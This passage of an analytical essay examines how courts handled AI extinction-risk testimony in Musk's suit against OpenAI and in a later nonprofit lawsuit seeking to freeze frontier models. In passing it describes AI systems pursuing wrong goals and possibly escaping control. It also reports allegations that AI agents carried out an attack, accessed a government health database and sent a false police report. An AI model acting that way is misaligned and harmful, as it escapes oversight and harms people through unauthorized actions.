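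The jurors did hear about extinction from Musk, who testified that when he helped to start OpenAI he feared AI "could also kill everyone." Courts often treat such a statement differently from an expert's opinion because it can be evidence of what the witness was thinking, and Musk's motives were part of the case. But jurors may not keep that distinction in mind. They heard the claim from a businessman with a stake in the outcome, while Russell, who could have explained the reasoning behind it, had to avoid the subject.

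The trial ended without any finding about AI. On May 18, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and concluded that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jury was advisory, so its findings did not bind her (Bloomberg Government, *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal (KTVU, 2026, *Live updates*).

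### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

In its motion to exclude Russell, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" who had made a career of warning that AI might kill off humanity. It described his views as "dystopian," "speculative" and "alarmist." The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reports that The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of a double standard. Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that a race at the expense of safety was irrelevant to the case, although OpenAI's charter warns of such a race.

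The Decoder mentions no reply from OpenAI to this charge. The closest thing to one came during the trial, when OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk's motives, arguing that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). That may be a good answer to Musk, but it does not explain how Russell can be an alarmist for holding a view that OpenAI's chief executive had signed his name to.

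OpenAI could have defended part of its position. The 2023 statement gives no probability, so Altman could sign it and still think that nobody has a scientific basis for putting the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year. He could also believe that governments should prioritize the danger and that a jury in a dispute over a charity should not hear about it. "Speculative" is a fair word for the numbers, but "alarmist" and "dystopian" are harder to reconcile with his signature because they apply to the warning itself.

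The contradiction is evidence about OpenAI's candor, but it is little evidence about the danger. Lawyers use whatever arguments may help their client, so the motion does not show that OpenAI's leaders had stopped believing in the risk. Altman's signature does not show that Russell is right either. The Midas Project had its own quarrel with OpenAI, which had sent it a sweeping subpoena during the lawsuit, but anyone can check the contradiction by comparing the motion with the statement.

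### If Russell had done his own analysis

Gonzalez Rogers was willing to let an expert give a number without an established formula. In the same order, she admitted an estimate by Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. OpenAI objected that he had no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. She replied that the issue was "not whether the Court agrees with Dr. Wazzan." He had explained his reasons, which included Musk's share of the early donations and the stake that OpenAI's founders had proposed for him in 2017. He had cited financial literature and drawn on his own experience of funding startups. The jury could decide how convincing his reasoning was.

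Russell might therefore have done better to give his own estimate. If he had listed the considerations behind it and explained how each affected the result, OpenAI could have cross-examined him on every step, and the hearsay objection would no longer have applied.

However, Wazzan was dividing up the value of a company that existed, and much of his evidence came from financial records. Suppose an AI scientist estimated the risk of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that developers build AGI by 2040, that they then lose control of it, and that the loss leads to extinction. Probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10% give a risk of 1%, while 80%, 50% and 40% give 16%. Many AI scientists would consider either set reasonable, and there are no past cases to show which is closer to the truth.

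An estimate like this does badly on the *Daubert* factors. Nobody can test it in time for the result to be useful or say how often the method gives wrong answers, and AI scientists do not agree on how to do the calculation. Breaking a question into steps is a respectable method in general, but under *Kumho Tire* the expert must also show that it gives a reliable answer to this particular question, and a judge could easily find that it does not.

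An opinion without a number would have a better chance of being admitted. An AI scientist could explain that developers cannot reliably determine what goals a system has learned, describe experiments in which systems pursued the wrong ones, and explain how a more capable system with the wrong goals might permanently escape control. Other specialists have reviewed and repeated some of those experiments. OpenAI's lawyers could still ask how far results from present systems apply to future ones, but a judge might well leave that question to the jury.

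Such an opinion would still have failed in Musk's case, as the April ruling shows. It might succeed in a trial over whether a company's AI is too dangerous to build, because the jury would then have to decide whether catastrophe was possible. The opinion would have much higher probative value, and it would be harder to argue that alarming the jurors was unfair.

### Why inadmissible does not mean untrue

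Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "There are risks, sure," and she did not find that AI poses no risk of extinction. She allowed the jury to hear Russell's other three opinions without finding that they were true. Another judge could rule differently on the same testimony, because a trial judge's order on evidence does not bind other courts, and appeals courts give trial judges broad discretion over experts. Her order also left room for her to change her mind if one side's evidence made an excluded subject relevant.

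Courts exclude a good deal of information that a sensible person would want. Jurors have to settle one dispute in a few weeks, without doing their own research or questioning people who aren't there. But if a friend told a passenger about to board a plane that half of the engineers who built it expected a crash, the passenger would be foolish to dismiss the warning as hearsay. The passenger should find out what the engineers actually said and why.

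Legislators can do the same. They can commission a study, summon the executives whose estimates Russell cited to explain their reasoning, and amend a law if the evidence changes. They can also act on smaller risks than a court usually can. A civil plaintiff generally has to prove that a claim is more likely than not to be true, and someone seeking an emergency order in federal court must show that the harm it would prevent is likely. A 10% chance of extinction might not meet either standard, but regulators already limit far smaller risks from nuclear reactors.

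### Suits that quote the companies' own warnings

The kind of trial Gonzalez Rogers imagined may come sooner than she expected. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. The groups want a court to freeze the companies' new models, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). They filed in a California state court. Rule 702 does not apply there, but California judges also exclude speculative expert opinions.

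Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the companies' warnings as evidence against them, and the plaintiffs write that the companies "are not wrong." It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity," and Musk's remark about "civilization destruction." Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

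These quotations could get around the objection that defeated Russell's fourth opinion. Courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, even when they would otherwise be hearsay, because a company does not need a chance to cross-examine itself. The statements do not have to be reliable, so a court could hear Amodei's 25 percent figure without any account of how he arrived at it, although an expert witness might not be allowed to repeat it.

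The quotations vary in value as evidence. Amodei's figure covers bad outcomes in general, not only extinction. Companies that sell shares list every danger they can think of, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so Anthropic's sentence about insurance is weaker evidence of alarm than it seems. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and the company could argue that he was not speaking for it.

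The plaintiffs also have evidence that requires no forecast. They describe the July attack by OpenAI's agents and later incidents in which, they allege, AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement by one of the plaintiffs, stresses bioweapons and cyberattacks rather than extinction. That emphasis is sensible because a court can examine an attack that has already happened, and specialists can explain which safeguards failed.

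The plaintiffs may still lose before any AI scientist testifies. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, from September, reports lawyers' doubts about whether anyone can sue to prevent an existential disaster. The California law the plaintiffs rely on requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which is difficult to show for a future catastrophe. The companies can also reply that they are managing the risks they describe. But to dispute the probabilities, they will have to argue that their own leaders gave numbers without a sound basis, as OpenAI argued about the figures in Russell's report.
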